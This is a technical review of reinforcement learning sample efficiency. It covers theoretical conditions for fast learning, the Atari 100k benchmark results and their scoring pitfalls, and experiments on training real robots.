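In 2017, Jiang and colleagues proposed a broader condition called Bellman rank. A candidate value function's error is the average difference between its estimate for a state and the sum of the reward that follows and its estimate for the next state. This error depends on which policy brought the agent to those states. The errors form a table with a row for each such policy and a column for each candidate. If the table has rank M, every row is a combination of the same M rows, so a candidate with no error on M suitably different policies has no error on any policy in the table.

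Suppose a robot's camera can produce 2^7056 images, but each image shows one of only ten underlying situations. A candidate's average error is the sum of its errors in the ten situations, each weighted by how often the policy leads there, so the rank is at most ten. The tabular guarantees do not improve when images resemble each other in this way. The known algorithm needs few samples, but Du and colleagues note that it is not computationally efficient in general.

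Low rank helps because it lets the agent reuse data, as a supervised learner does. In 2021, Du, Kakade and five others built a wider family, the bilinear classes, on this idea. In a bilinear class, a candidate's error is bounded by a product of two lists of numbers, one describing the candidate and the other the policy that collected the data, and data from one policy must be enough to estimate every candidate's error. The decision-estimation coefficient, which Dylan Foster and colleagues introduced the same year, does not require this linear form. Given a list of environments that might be the true one, it measures how much reward an agent must give up, in the worst case, for the information it gains. Fast learning is impossible if the coefficient is large, but possible if it is small and the list is not too long. The coefficient is large in the tree because each wrong room forfeits a whole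 episode's reward and eliminates only one possibility.

Wang and colleagues found two conditions that make learning sample-efficient when the features are exact and one action is clearly best. One requires that a policy's shortfall from the best policy is not concentrated in a few rare states, and the other limits how heavily the features can depend on rare extremes. Each must hold for every policy the agent might follow, and both fail in the hard environments.

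Engineers can sometimes prove such a condition from what they know about a system, for instance when linear equations describe a machine's motion. This would be very hard to do for a household or a market. Each condition covers states, policies or candidate functions that the agent has not yet tried, so the agent's data can disprove the condition but cannot prove that it holds everywhere.

Some experimental evidence suggests that the difficulty is real. Chaudhry and Ren describe a test on a simulated two-legged walker in which researchers used features from a network already trained to evaluate a policy to estimate that policy's value from a fixed set of recorded data. The method worked well with a million samples from the policy itself. Adding data from random behaviour made the estimates much worse, even in a half-and-half mixture, although the extra data covered more of the environment.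 The result is only indirectly relevant, though, because an agent that collects its own data could have gone back and checked its estimates.

### Predicting when deep reinforcement learning works

Most practical agents explore by random variation, which takes exponentially long in the worst case, yet they often succeed. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) tried to find out why in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*. They collected 155 environments without randomness: 67 based on Atari games, 55 levels from Procgen (a set of computer-generated games) and 33 small grid worlds from MiniGrid. For each environment, a program listed every reachable state, up to tens of millions, and the result of every action. The researchers could then calculate the theoretical bounds exactly and compare them with the performance of PPO, a popular deep reinforcement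 learning algorithm.

In about two-thirds of the environments, an agent could play perfectly by always choosing the action that would give the highest average return if all later moves were random. PPO found an optimal policy within 5 million steps in 80 of the 104 environments with this property, but in only 15 of the 51 without it. Predicting that PPO will succeed only where the property holds is therefore correct in 75 per cent of the environments, compared with 61 per cent for always predicting success.

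To generalise this, they considered a simple algorithm that tries every sequence of the next k actions, finishes each attempt with random moves, and repeats this m times per sequence. It then commits to the first action of the best sequence and moves on to the next step. With A actions and episodes of T steps, it uses about T² A^k m steps in total. Laidlaw and colleagues combine k and m into one number,

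effective horizon = k + log_A m

so that the total becomes T² multiplied by A to the power of the effective horizon. (The term has a different meaning in the tabular theory, where it stands for 1/(1−γ).) If an environment has 3 actions and 100 steps, there are about 5 × 10^47 possible sequences. If looking 2 steps ahead with 9 random continuations is enough, the effective horizon is 4 and the algorithm needs about 810,000 steps.

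Bounds based on this measure matched the actual sample needs of PPO and DQN, another standard algorithm, better than earlier bounds did on all four criteria that Laidlaw and colleagues used. The measure also predicted when extra intermediate rewards would help, and when it would help to start from a policy trained on human data or on a similar environment. For example, if earlier training makes an agent choose correctly 90 per cent of the time at each of the combination lock's 20 presses, it opens the lock in about one episode in eight, rather than one in a million. The number of episodes needed still grows exponentially with the number of presses, but prior knowledge can slow that growth enough that it doesn't matter for tasks of moderate length.

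The effective horizon explains the success of agents that explore at random, and it can overstate how hard a task is. The lock with a display has an effective horizon of about 20, although a systematic explorer opens it within 21 episodes. Laidlaw and colleagues also used environments without randomness and limited episodes to between 10 and 200 steps, so an agent could succeed by memorising one sequence of actions without generalising. They reported promising early results for environments with randomness. Calculating the measure exactly requires the full table of states, so it is more useful for explaining results in known games than for predicting how an agent will perform in an unknown environment.

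### Agents for any computable environment

The structural conditions all restrict the environment in advance. Another line of research studies agents meant to cope with any environment a computer program could simulate. Its central model is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI begins with a prior, which assigns a weight to every computable environment, typically giving more to those that short programs can describe. After each observation, it shifts weight towards the environments that made the observation likely, then takes the action with the highest expected return under the resulting mixture. No computer can carry out these calculations exactly, so AIXI serves as an ideal of learning with unlimited computation.

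Even this ideal is not guaranteed to succeed in every environment. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors that lock behind it. In one world, the left door leads to a reward of 1 at every step forever and the right door leads to no reward. In another world, the doors are swapped. Whichever door the agent chooses, in one of the two worlds it will never receive any reward, however intelligent it is and however long it runs. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter accepts that no universal agent, including AIXI, can in general come to perform as well as an agent that knew the environment from the start.

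Whether AIXI eventually chooses well from wherever it has ended up depends on its prior. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that some priors make AIXI fail drastically, even though each gives weight to every computable environment. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), describes a "dogmatic" prior that makes AIXI stick to any given computable policy, as long as the policy's expected rewards do not fall too close to zero. Such a prior puts most of its weight on worlds where any departure from the policy leads to permanent ruin. Like the grid agent that settled for the exit, AIXI then never tries anything else, so it never finds out that departing from the policy would not have led to ruin.

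In supervised learning, extra data usually overcomes a poor prior. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI, by contrast, keeps the bias of its prior indefinitely, because it chooses which evidence it sees. They also examined a proposed measure of intelligence that averages an agent's performance over all computable environments. Depending on the prior used to weight the environments, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum, and any computable policy can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. The claim that AIXI is the most intelligent possible agent therefore holds only relative to a particular prior, and nobody has found a neutral way to choose one.

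According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), exploration methods such as Thompson sampling can alleviate the failure to converge. In Thompson sampling, the agent picks one environment at random according to its current weights, acts for a while as if that environment were real, and then picks again. But exploring can lead the agent into a trap, and if the trap is inescapable, the agent counts as optimal from then on because no action could do better. Guarantees about eventual behaviour also don't limit how long the agent takes to reach that behaviour.

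In *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag bound the learning time of an agent that knows its environment is one of N candidates, which may be of any kind. The bound grows with N. Growth in proportion to N is sometimes unavoidable, as with the lock without a display, where each of the million or so combinations is a separate candidate environment that takes an episode to rule out. A supervised learner with as many candidate rules would need a number of examples proportional to log N, which is about 14. Since there are infinitely many computable environments, a bound of this form gives no finite learning time for an agent that must be ready for all of them.

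### An agent simpler than its world

*Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (Dong, Van Roy and Zhou, 2021) gives a guarantee on learning time that does not depend on the complexity of the environment. The agent compresses its history into one of a limited number of internal states and runs an optimistic version of Q-learning on them. Its learning time depends on the number of internal states and on how long it takes to evaluate the best policy that those states allow. The environment need not be a Markov decision process or be divided into episodes.

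In one example, the agent runs a service station that can hold one customer. Each customer pays $1, and fast service costs $0.50 per time step while slow service is free. Future business depends on the station's reputation, which reflects the longest waiting time among the last dozen customers. The agent's internal state records only whether a customer is present, not the station's reputation. In simulations, the agent still learned that fast service brought in more customers, while two simpler agents never moved away from slow service.

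This result comes closer than any other here to the guarantee that Silver and colleagues could not give. However, the agent's long-run loss per step can still be as large as a constant multiple of the "distortion", which measures how much the true values differ between histories that the agent treats as the same. If an agent in front of the silent lock cannot tell a correct sequence of presses from a wrong one, it will settle down quickly and earn nothing, which is consistent with the guarantee because the distortion is large. The definition of the time needed to judge a policy also requires the policy's long-run average reward to be the same from every starting history, which rules out a policy that could not recover from a trap. The difficulty therefore shifts from learning time to the choice of internal states, which the agent's designer has to supply.

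### Worst cases and natural environments

An exponential lower bound means that for every possible learner, there is an environment of the stated kind in which it learns slowly. The bound doesn't measure how common such environments are. Du and colleagues argue that their examples are not unusual, since almost any random choice of features makes the tree hard. But features that a network has learned from related tasks are not random, and few tasks give as few clues about where the reward is as the tree does. Password systems do, because they are designed to make guessing fail, but a founder who is on the right track usually sees some early customers.

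The results of Laidlaw and colleagues also support this view, since random play already revealed the right moves in most of their games. But this is weak evidence about nature, because people designed those games for players to learn. Traps plainly exist outside mathematics, since animals can die and robots can break. If nothing in an agent's earlier experience hints at which unfamiliar action is fatal, no improvement in algorithms will let it find out safely by trial and error.

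"Reward is enough" makes no simplifying assumptions, but the lower bounds show that no agent can be guaranteed to learn fast without some assumption about the environment or prior knowledge of it. The paper's conjecture that powerful agents will learn well in practice therefore depends on the factual claim that natural environments have enough regularity and that agents can find and use it. Theorists cannot prove this claim from the definition of reinforcement learning, so the case for it depends on how quickly agents learn in tests.

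## Benchmark experiments in simulated games

Most tests of learning speed use games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s. Every agent plays the same games on an emulator. The agent sees the screen and receives changes in the score as its reward, and it has to find out which object it controls. The console shows 60 frames per second, so an agent's experience is easy to convert into hours of play.

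### From weeks of play to two hours

In February 2015, DeepMind published DQN (deep Q-network), which combined Q-learning with a neural network that took screen pixels as input. Using the same settings for all 49 games, it reached a level comparable to a professional games tester's. It trained on 200 million frames per game, equivalent to 926 hours of play, or about 38.5 days without a break. This amount of training became the standard for later agents.

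The best-known agents of the following years used far more experience. *GDI* (2021) estimates that Agent57, a later DeepMind agent that rivalled human Atari records, used tens of years of play, while people have set such records after a few months or years. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron et al., 2023) estimates that a person would need tens of thousands of years to gather as much experience as AlphaGo, DeepMind's first champion-level Go program, or OpenAI Five, which played the team game Dota 2. AlphaZero and AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, date from the same period and also trained large networks on as many games as the computers could simulate.

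In 2020, Kaiser and colleagues introduced Atari 100k, a test that limits the agent's experience. The agent gets 100,000 steps in each of 26 games and trains a new network for each one. It repeats each action for four frames, so the limit is 400,000 frames, or 111 minutes of play. DeepMind's human scores come from a professional tester who had also practiced for about two hours.

### The human-normalised score

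A good result is 21 points in Pong and tens of thousands in some other games. To compare them, researchers rescale the points in each game:

score = (agent's points − random player's points) / (tester's points − random player's points)

A score of 0 means the agent plays no better than chance, and a score of 1 means it matches the tester. In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, random play earned 1.7 points and the tester earned 30.5. BBF, the agent that Schwarzer and colleagues developed, averaged 370.6 points after two hours, which is a score of 12.8.

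That figure partly reflects the tester's weak play, since clearing one screen of Breakout is worth 448 points. The tester was neither a beginner nor an expert at these games. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026) notes that some researchers divide by the best human result instead, which makes a score of 1 much harder to reach. A point also counts for more in some games than in others. According to the reference values in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026), the tester beat random play by about 1,070 points in Krull and about 69,500 in Private Eye. An extra thousand points therefore adds about 0.94 to an agent's score in Krull but only about 0.014 in Private Eye.

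The choice of average matters too. A few games can dominate the mean. BBF has a mean score of 2.25, but four games (Breakout, Demon Attack, Boxing and Krull) contribute 57 per cent of the total, and the mean falls to about 1.8 without Breakout. The median, which is 0.92 for BBF, can hide complete failures. BBF earned 40 points in Private Eye, where the tester earned almost 70,000, and its median would have been the same if it had earned half the tester's points there. The mean and median can also rank agents differently. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) reports a mean of 1.46 and a median of 0.37 for the agent DIAMOND, and a mean of 1.34 and a median of 0.51 for its own agent, EMERALD.

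Many researchers now prefer the interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of all runs and averages the rest. BBF's interquartile mean is 1.045, which Schwarzer and colleagues call superhuman, although the agent beat the tester in only 12 of the 26 games. They also report how far an agent falls short of 1 on average, counting scores above 1 as 1. BBF's shortfall is 0.34, and in 2023 no agent could bring it to zero without far more than two hours of play.

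Agents can also be compared directly by how much experience they need to reach the same IQM. To reach an IQM of 1 on the 26 games, DQN and its successor Rainbow need at least 16 times as many steps as BBF, or about 30 hours of play. SR-SPR, the agent on which BBF is based, needs about nine hours.

### Reusing stored experience

The simplest form of Q-learning uses each step for one update and then discards it. DQN stores past steps in a memory called a replay buffer and trains on random batches from it. It can therefore use each step many times, and each batch contains a mixture of situations instead of a run of nearly identical screens. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* reports that performance deteriorated severely when the developers switched replay off.

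The replay ratio is the number of network updates per step of play. DQN makes one update every four steps, a ratio of 0.25. If each batch contains 32 stored steps, the network trains on each step eight times on average. BBF uses a ratio of 8, so with the same batch size it trains on each step 256 times on average.

Raising the replay ratio alone usually fails, because the network fits its first few thousand steps too closely and then learns poorly from later ones. In 2022, Nikishin and colleagues reduced this problem by regularly resetting the last layers of the network to random values while keeping the replay buffer. The new layers then learned from everything the agent had seen so far, including the better play of later episodes. In 2023, D'Oro and colleagues also moved the earlier layers a fifth of the way towards random values at each reset, which let them raise the ratio to 16. Their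 agent, SR-SPR, reached an IQM of 0.63, compared with 0.34 for the same kind of agent without resets.

BBF resets its network every 40,000 updates, which gives it 20 cycles in a two-hour run. It fully resets the later layers and moves the early ones halfway towards random values. Right after a reset, the network's predictions are of little use, so the agent adds up ten recorded rewards before relying on a prediction. Over the next 10,000 updates, it reduces this number to three, because long sequences of rewards reflect the moves of an older and worse policy. Meanwhile, it raises the discount factor from 0.97 to 0.997, which lengthens the effective horizon from about 33 steps to about 333. Schwarzer and colleagues tested fixed values for both settings, and the agent did worse.

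### Predicting the future and enlarging the network

Many steps in an Atari game bring no points, so an agent that learns only from the score learns little from them. SPR (self-predictive representations), a method from 2021, adds a second task. The network turns the screen into a list of numbers, its internal representation, and uses this list and the next few actions to predict the lists it will compute for the screens that follow. Each step then yields a prediction error to learn from, whether or not the score changes. Sutton answered the complaint that rewards are too sparse by saying that an agent learns from all its sensations. The benefit is measurable here, since performance dropped substantially when Schwarzer and colleagues removed this task from BBF. EfficientZero, a very different agent that plans ahead, has a nearly identical component.

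Larger networks can represent more, but with so little data they also overfit more easily. SR-SPR performs best at the standard network width or twice that width, and its scores collapse in wider networks. BBF uses a 15-layer network four times the usual width, and its performance improves as the network grows to that size. In addition to the harder resets, it relies on weight decay, which keeps the network's parameters small, and on a slowly changing copy of the network that supplies the predictions used in updates. At every replay ratio tested, its IQM is about 0.45 higher than SR-SPR's.

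Making BBF's network even larger does not help by itself. In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) widened it by another factor of five, and its interquartile mean (IQM) score fell from 0.84 to 0.72. They then used a similar number of parameters for five separate networks of the original size, each with its own replay buffer, and averaged their predictions. Averaging partly cancels independent errors, and the IQM rose to 0.96.

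This improvement required about eight times as much computation as a single BBF agent. All three agents ran at a replay ratio of 2 to save computing time. At a ratio of 8, BBF performs four times as many updates, and the original BBF scored 1.045 with that setting, so extra updates seem to raise the score with less computation than the ensemble does. Feigenbaum and colleagues expect their ensemble to also benefit from a higher ratio, but they have not tested this.

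### Planning with a learned model

EfficientZero, which Ye and colleagues published in 2021, learns to predict the game and uses the predictions to look ahead. One network compresses the screen into an internal state. A second predicts the next state and the reward for any action, a third picks out promising actions, and a fourth estimates the return from a state. Before each move, the agent uses these networks to search a tree of possible continuations. The search usually finds a better move than the third network picked, so the agent trains that network to pick the better move. It also uses the search's values to correct the fourth network.

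EfficientZero's predecessor, MuZero, works in much the same way, but after two hours of play it reaches a mean score of 0.56 and a median of 0.23, compared with 1.95 and 1.09 for EfficientZero. The difference stems largely from how each agent learns its model. MuZero's model learns mainly by predicting rewards, values and moves, whereas EfficientZero also compares each predicted state with the state that the network computes from the real next screen.

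Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *EfficientZero V2*, changed both the search and the use of old data. The new search samples possible actions and repeatedly discards the worse half, so most of the computation goes to the most promising ones. The rewards recorded after an old step reflect the play of a much weaker agent, so EfficientZero V2 estimates the old state's value by playing on from it in the model with the current policy. The agent still uses the recorded rewards for very recent steps, and early in training, when the model has seen little data and makes large errors.

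The agent's mean score was 2.43 and its median was 1.29. Wang and colleagues also tested it on 40 simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole or making a four-legged body walk, with 50,000 to 200,000 steps each. It beat DreamerV3, the leading general-purpose agent, on 50 of the 66 tasks overall. TD-MPC2, a rival planner, did slightly better on tasks where the agents received positions and speeds instead of images.

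EfficientZero V2 scored zero in Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road. An agent sees no reward until it first gets the chicken across, and random play scores zero. A model learned only from failed crossings contains no reward to plan for. Agents without a model, including BBF, do get the chicken across.

### Practice inside a learned model

An agent can also practice in a learned model. Kaiser and colleagues tried this in SimPLe, the agent they published with the benchmark, and Hafner and colleagues developed the idea further in the Dreamer series. DreamerV3 learns a compact model from its real steps, then trains its policy by trial and error on imagined 15-step sequences generated by the model. Each real step can be the starting point for many imagined ones. During the game, the agent follows its policy without search, so each move takes little computation.

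The model's mistakes can accumulate over an imagined sequence, and the policy can learn to exploit those mistakes in ways that don't work in the real game. Wang and colleagues suspect that 15 steps may already be too many. DreamerV3 has a mean score of 1.12 but a median of only 0.49, and most work since then has gone into better models. *Learning Transformer-based World Models with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2025) reports a mean of 1.62 and a median of 0.77 for TWISTER, an agent whose model learns to tell the real future state from false alternatives. *Simulus* (2025), which combines several earlier improvements, reached 1.65 and 0.98.

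### Results and computing costs

| Agent | Year | Hours of play per game | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 2015 | 926 | comparable to the tester across 49 games |
| OpenAI Five (Dota 2) | 2019 | over 100 million | beat professional players |
| Agent57 | 2020 | over 100,000 | rivalled human records |
| SimPLe | 2020 | 1.85 | mean 0.44, median 0.14 |
| EfficientZero | 2021 | 1.85 | mean 1.95, median 1.09 |
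| DreamerV3 | 2023 | 1.85 | mean 1.12, median 0.49 |
| BBF | 2023 | 1.85 | mean 2.25, median 0.92 |
| EfficientZero V2 | 2024 | 1.85 | mean 2.43, median 1.29 |
| TWISTER | 2025 | 1.85 | mean 1.62, median 0.77 |
| Simulus | 2025 | 1.85 | mean 1.65, median 0.98 |

Small differences in such tables mean little. Researchers copy baseline results from one another, and the copied figures do not always match. SimPLe's mean is 0.44 in one paper and 0.33 in others. The per-game scores printed for EfficientZero V2 average about 2.7, although the stated mean is 2.43. The number of runs also varies. Schwarzer and colleagues trained BBF 50 times on each game, while the figures for the first EfficientZero come from three runs.

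Agents clearly improved greatly between 2020 and 2024, but none of the later agents covered here has overtaken EfficientZero V2, which the 2025 paper on EMERALD still called the state of the art. Some work from 2026 uses less demanding comparisons. For example, *NASDAQ* (2026) compares its agent with Rainbow, SPR and DreamerV3, and reports 17 points in Breakout, where EfficientZero V2 scored 400.

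Sample-efficient agents need a lot of computation for each step of play. BBF takes about ten hours on half of an Nvidia A100, a graphics processor for data centres, to learn from less than two hours of play. EfficientZero takes about eight and a half hours but uses four graphics processors and 512 processor cores. IRIS, a 2023 agent that practises inside a learned model, uses half an A100 for a week. Computing requirements have since fallen. *Simple, Good, Fast* (2025) describes a stripped-down world-model agent that trains in an hour and a half on one A100, though it scores lower than the best agents.

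BBF uses fewer samples and fewer updates than DQN. It performs about 800,000 updates in two hours of play, compared with about 12.5 million in 926 hours for DQN. However, each BBF update takes much more computation because the network is larger.

### Do rankings hold for longer training?

*Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms* (Korkmaz, 2026), presented at the AAAI conference, argues that the habit of comparing new algorithms for scarce data with the best algorithm for plentiful data has misled the field for years.

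The mathematical part of the study builds on a result about agents that predict values with a weighted sum of d features. Leaving aside constants and the length of an episode, the best achievable regret after K episodes grows as

d√K + √d · I · K

where I measures how badly the features violate the completeness condition that makes fast learning possible. The first term is the price of estimating d weights, and the second comes from an error that more data cannot remove. Suppose a small model has 10 features and I = 0.1, while a large one has 100 features and I = 0.001. After 10,000 episodes, the formula gives about 4,200 for the small model and 10,100 for the large one. After a million episodes, it gives 326,000 and 110,000, so the order has reversed.

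Korkmaz trained seven standard algorithms on Atari games, both with 100,000 steps and with 200 million frames. Three of them, C51, QRDQN and IQN, learn the range of possible returns from each action instead of just the average, which helps when data are plentiful. With 100,000 steps, their median scores were between 0.05 and 0.09. The dueling network, a simpler algorithm from 2016 that separately estimates how good a state is and how much each action adds, had a median of 0.23. However, C51 had a slightly higher mean score (0.31) than the dueling network (0.29).

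Omitting the dueling network from earlier comparisons made the gains from a later method, DrQ, look larger. In 2021, DrQ's developers reported an 82 per cent improvement over a version of Rainbow adapted to scarce data. But DrQ is based on the dueling network, and Korkmaz finds that its advantage over that network is 11 per cent. In a later reproduction by other researchers, DrQ did worse than the dueling network.

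This weakens claims about individual methods more than the overall trend, since BBF's median is four times that of the dueling network. It also fits other findings. When Schwarzer and colleagues continued training to a million steps, or about 18 hours of play, SR-SPR gradually lost its lead over SPR, while BBF kept its lead and matched what Rainbow achieves after 370 hours. Wang and colleagues found that EfficientZero V2's advantage shrinks as all agents get more data. A two-hour ranking is therefore relevant to someone with a single slow machine, but a poor guide to which method will do best with a fast simulator.

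### When samples are cheap

Those who doubt that sample efficiency matters much can point to Go. Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, notes that people need years of training to play it well and that China, Korea and Japan have special schools for it. AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016, a result experts had thought was at least ten years away. AlphaZero later started from random moves and surpassed the best human players within days.

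These programs learned very slowly per hour of play. They needed tens of thousands of years of experience, several thousand times the roughly four years of continuous play that a professional would accumulate by practising ten hours a day for ten years. They still learned far faster than any person in calendar time, because they gathered that experience from thousands of simulated games running at once.

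Go is an unusually favourable case, though, because its rules fit into a few lines of code, the simulated game is identical to the real one, and the program can play against itself. Commercial video games are less favourable. In *Human-Like Goalkeeping in a Realistic Football Simulation*, Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues (2025) trained a goalkeeper for EA SPORTS FC 25, a football game that runs at only three times normal speed even without its graphics. They reset the agent's networks completely every 100,000 steps, then trained it for a long time on stored data without playing. At first, half of each training batch came from recordings of the game's existing, hand-coded goalkeeper.

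The agent surpassed the hand-written goalkeeper in less than a day, whereas a standard algorithm needed four days to equal it. Against an experienced human player, the agent saved 54 per cent of shots, compared with 48 per cent for the hand-written goalkeeper. The developers change the game constantly and may have to retrain the agent each time, so faster training is valuable to them. In this case, the techniques from the Atari experiments reduced the training time as well as the amount of play needed.

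### Games the researchers already know

Each BBF network receives only two hours of play, but designing the agent took far more play. Schwarzer and colleagues trained BBF 1,300 times to obtain its headline scores, a total of about 100 days of play, and ran further trials to choose the network size, reset interval and discount factors. They also started from algorithms that other researchers had been adjusting on the same games since 2015. The benchmark's measure of experience excludes this outer loop, in which people rather than a program do the learning.

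The 26 games are not a neutral sample. Korkmaz reports that Kaiser and colleagues selected games in which their own agent or Rainbow had done well. Feigenbaum and colleagues say the games do not demand advanced exploration or memory, so the set largely omits tasks like the combination lock, which are the hardest according to the theory.

To test how much BBF's score depended on the benchmark's selection of games, Schwarzer and colleagues ran it on 29 other Atari games. It scored considerably lower, but so did DQN, which predates the benchmark. On both sets, BBF after two hours of play roughly matched DQN after 500 times as much data. Most of BBF's components helped even more in the new games. BBF also coped when the emulator repeated the previous action instead of the chosen one a quarter of the time, which prevents an agent from succeeding by memorising a fixed sequence of moves.

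Success on the other 29 Atari games is good evidence that the techniques are not specific to the original 26. But all of these games run on the same console, with the same screen, the same few buttons and a score that rises when the player does well, and researchers had known the other 29 for years. The agents also start from scratch on each game, so learning Breakout does not help them with Pong. Benchmarks made of unfamiliar games, such as ARC-AGI-3, test whether an agent can carry over what it has learned. Measuring how quickly people improve requires a record of their play from the first minute, not just a tester's final score.

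## Experiments with robots in real time

Physical robots face limits that are harder to remove than the two-hour limit in the Atari tests, which researchers chose and can extend by running the emulator longer. A robot arm moves no faster in training than in use. Ten arms gather experience ten times as fast as one, but someone has to buy, house and maintain them all. Falls and collisions wear out parts, and a person often has to put the objects back before the robot can try again.

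### Half a million grasps

In *QT-Opt*, Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues (2018) trained seven robot arms to pick objects out of a bin, using only the picture from a camera over each arm's shoulder. An episode lasted up to 20 steps. At each step the arm could move, turn, open or close its gripper, or stop. It received a reward of 1 if it ended the episode holding an object high enough, and lost 0.05 for every step it took. The arm then dropped the object back into the bin, and a program compared the camera images to judge the result, so no person had to.

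QT-Opt is a form of Q-learning for continuous actions. A network estimates the value of any movement, given the picture. To choose a movement, the program draws 64 at random, keeps the six that the network rates highest, and draws another 64 similar to those six. Because Q-learning can reuse old data, the researchers pooled 580,000 grasps from several experiments over four months. Training on this stored data alone gave a success rate of 87 per cent on objects the arms had never handled. Another 28,000 grasps, collected with the policy as it trained, raised the rate to 96 per cent.

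So 5 per cent more data removed about two-thirds of the failures. Kalashnikov and colleagues think the new grasps helped so much because they exposed movements that the network had overrated. An agent that learns only from recordings cannot check its estimates this way, a weakness that the theory of large environments predicts.

Random movements of the arms would almost never have picked anything up, so a hand-written program that succeeded 15 to 30 per cent of the time collected the first data. Staff changed the objects every four hours during the working day. In a comparison on stored data, giving the network the gripper's height and whether it was open raised the success rate from 53 to 70 per cent.

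### How long would ten times as much data take?

Kalashnikov and colleagues report about 800 robot-hours of data, or 725 grasps per robot-hour, which is one every five seconds. Seven arms running continuously would reach 800 hours in less than five days, but the collection took four months. Over 120 days, each arm averaged about 690 grasps a day, or 29 an hour averaged over all 24 hours. The 800 hours presumably exclude stoppages, repairs and the gaps between experiments.

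Ten times as much data would be 5.8 million grasps. Seven arms would need 48 days to collect it if each made one grasp every five seconds without a break. At the pace they achieved in practice, they would need 40 months, and finishing in four months would take 70 arms. The 40-month estimate is safer because it includes interruptions. A simulator running 500 copies at twenty times normal speed could supply the same amount of experience, about 8,000 hours at five seconds per grasp, in 48 minutes.

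A robot that had to learn ten skills of similar difficulty from scratch would need about this much data. Kalashnikov, Varley and colleagues (2021), in *MT-Opt*, call the data requirement reasonable for a single skill but daunting for a general-purpose robot. They trained one network on 12 tasks, again with seven robots, and shared data between the tasks. For example, an attempt to put food on a plate can also serve as practice for putting it in a bowl, once a program has judged whether the final image shows success at the second task. Sharing every attempt with every task worked badly, because failures at unrelated tasks swamped the informative attempts. Sharing data reduces the amount of new data needed for each additional skill, but the total remains high.

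### Training in a simulator and transferring the result

The main way round the limit is to train a policy in simulation and then run it on the real robot. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI did this with a five-fingered hand. They trained the networks that controlled the hand and interpreted the camera images entirely in simulation, and the real hand could then solve a Rubik's cube.

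No simulator reproduces friction, weight and the play in a joint exactly, and a policy tuned to one set of values may fail on slightly different ones. The researchers therefore trained on many randomised versions of the environment, so that the real hand would resemble one more variation. Their program made these versions harder as training went on. The policy also had a memory and showed signs of learning during use, apparently adjusting to the particular hand it controlled. In that case, the slow outer loop ran in the simulator, where experience is easy to generate, and only the fast inner loop had to run on the real hand.

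Randomisation can prepare a policy only for differences the simulator can represent. Rigid parts in a known scene are fairly easy to simulate, but soft, sticky or fast-moving ones are much harder. One task in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) is to knock a single block out of a Jenga tower with a whip. The whip bends and pushes air aside, and the researchers regard its dynamics as intractably complex. Their robot learned the stroke on a real tower in an hour and a quarter.

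Even for ordinary handling tasks, a conventional simulator can be a poor substitute for a real robot. *World-Gymnast* (2026) compares training in such a simulator with training in a model learned from videos of real robots, and reports that training in the learned model gave up to twice the performance on a real arm.

### From months to hours

Learning directly on the robot has also become much faster. In *A Walk in the Park* (2022), a four-legged robot learned to walk in fewer than 20,000 steps of experience, which took about 17 minutes, or 20 with interruptions. After five minutes it could inch forward. After ten it took long strides but lost its balance, and by fifteen it had settled on a more cautious gait that kept it upright. It learned from scratch on each surface, including a memory-foam mattress that it sank into at first. This is a far narrower achievement than QT-Opt's, because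 the robot only had to learn to walk on the surface beneath it, while QT-Opt's arms had to handle unfamiliar objects.

Luo and colleagues developed HIL-SERL for handling and assembly by adding human corrections to an earlier system called SERL. A person first steers the arm through the task 20 to 30 times. The researchers also train a small network to recognise success and supply the reward, using about 1,200 labelled examples that take around five minutes to collect. The robot then practises by itself while an operator watches and takes over with a hand controller when it gets stuck. Each training batch is half human data and half the robot's own attempts. Corrections are frequent at first and fall to zero as the policy improves.

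The system learned 12 tasks, including plugging memory into a motherboard, assembling parts of an IKEA shelf and flipping an object in a pan. Counting resets and computation, eleven took between 1 and 2.5 hours each, and fitting a timing belt took 6 hours. Every final policy succeeded in all 100 of its test attempts. The 12 tasks together took just under 24 hours, compared with QT-Opt's 800 robot-hours for one skill.

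But each of these policies handles one set of parts from a limited range of starting positions. When other researchers tried HIL-SERL on four tasks with a much wider range, it averaged 5.5 successes in 30 attempts. It failed every time to pick up a cube that could be anywhere on the work surface, but after more practice it succeeded in 27 of 30 attempts.

### Improving pre-trained robot models

Since 2025, much of the work has started from vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce motor commands. Developers train these models on pictures and text from the web and on recordings of people operating robots by remote control. The trained models can attempt many tasks immediately, though often slowly and unreliably. Reinforcement learning then improves their performance on a particular task.

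*π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Physical Intelligence trained robots to make espresso, fold laundry and assemble boxes. The model had first learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, equivalent to more than two years of continuous operation. The robot then practised each task, with an operator correcting some attempts. A second network estimated how far each moment was from success, and the researchers used these estimates to label every action as better or worse than a set standard. They trained the model to reproduce both kinds of action together with their labels, then prompted it to produce the better kind.

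On the hardest tasks, the number of successes per hour more than doubled and the failure rate roughly halved. One robot made espresso for 13 hours without a break.

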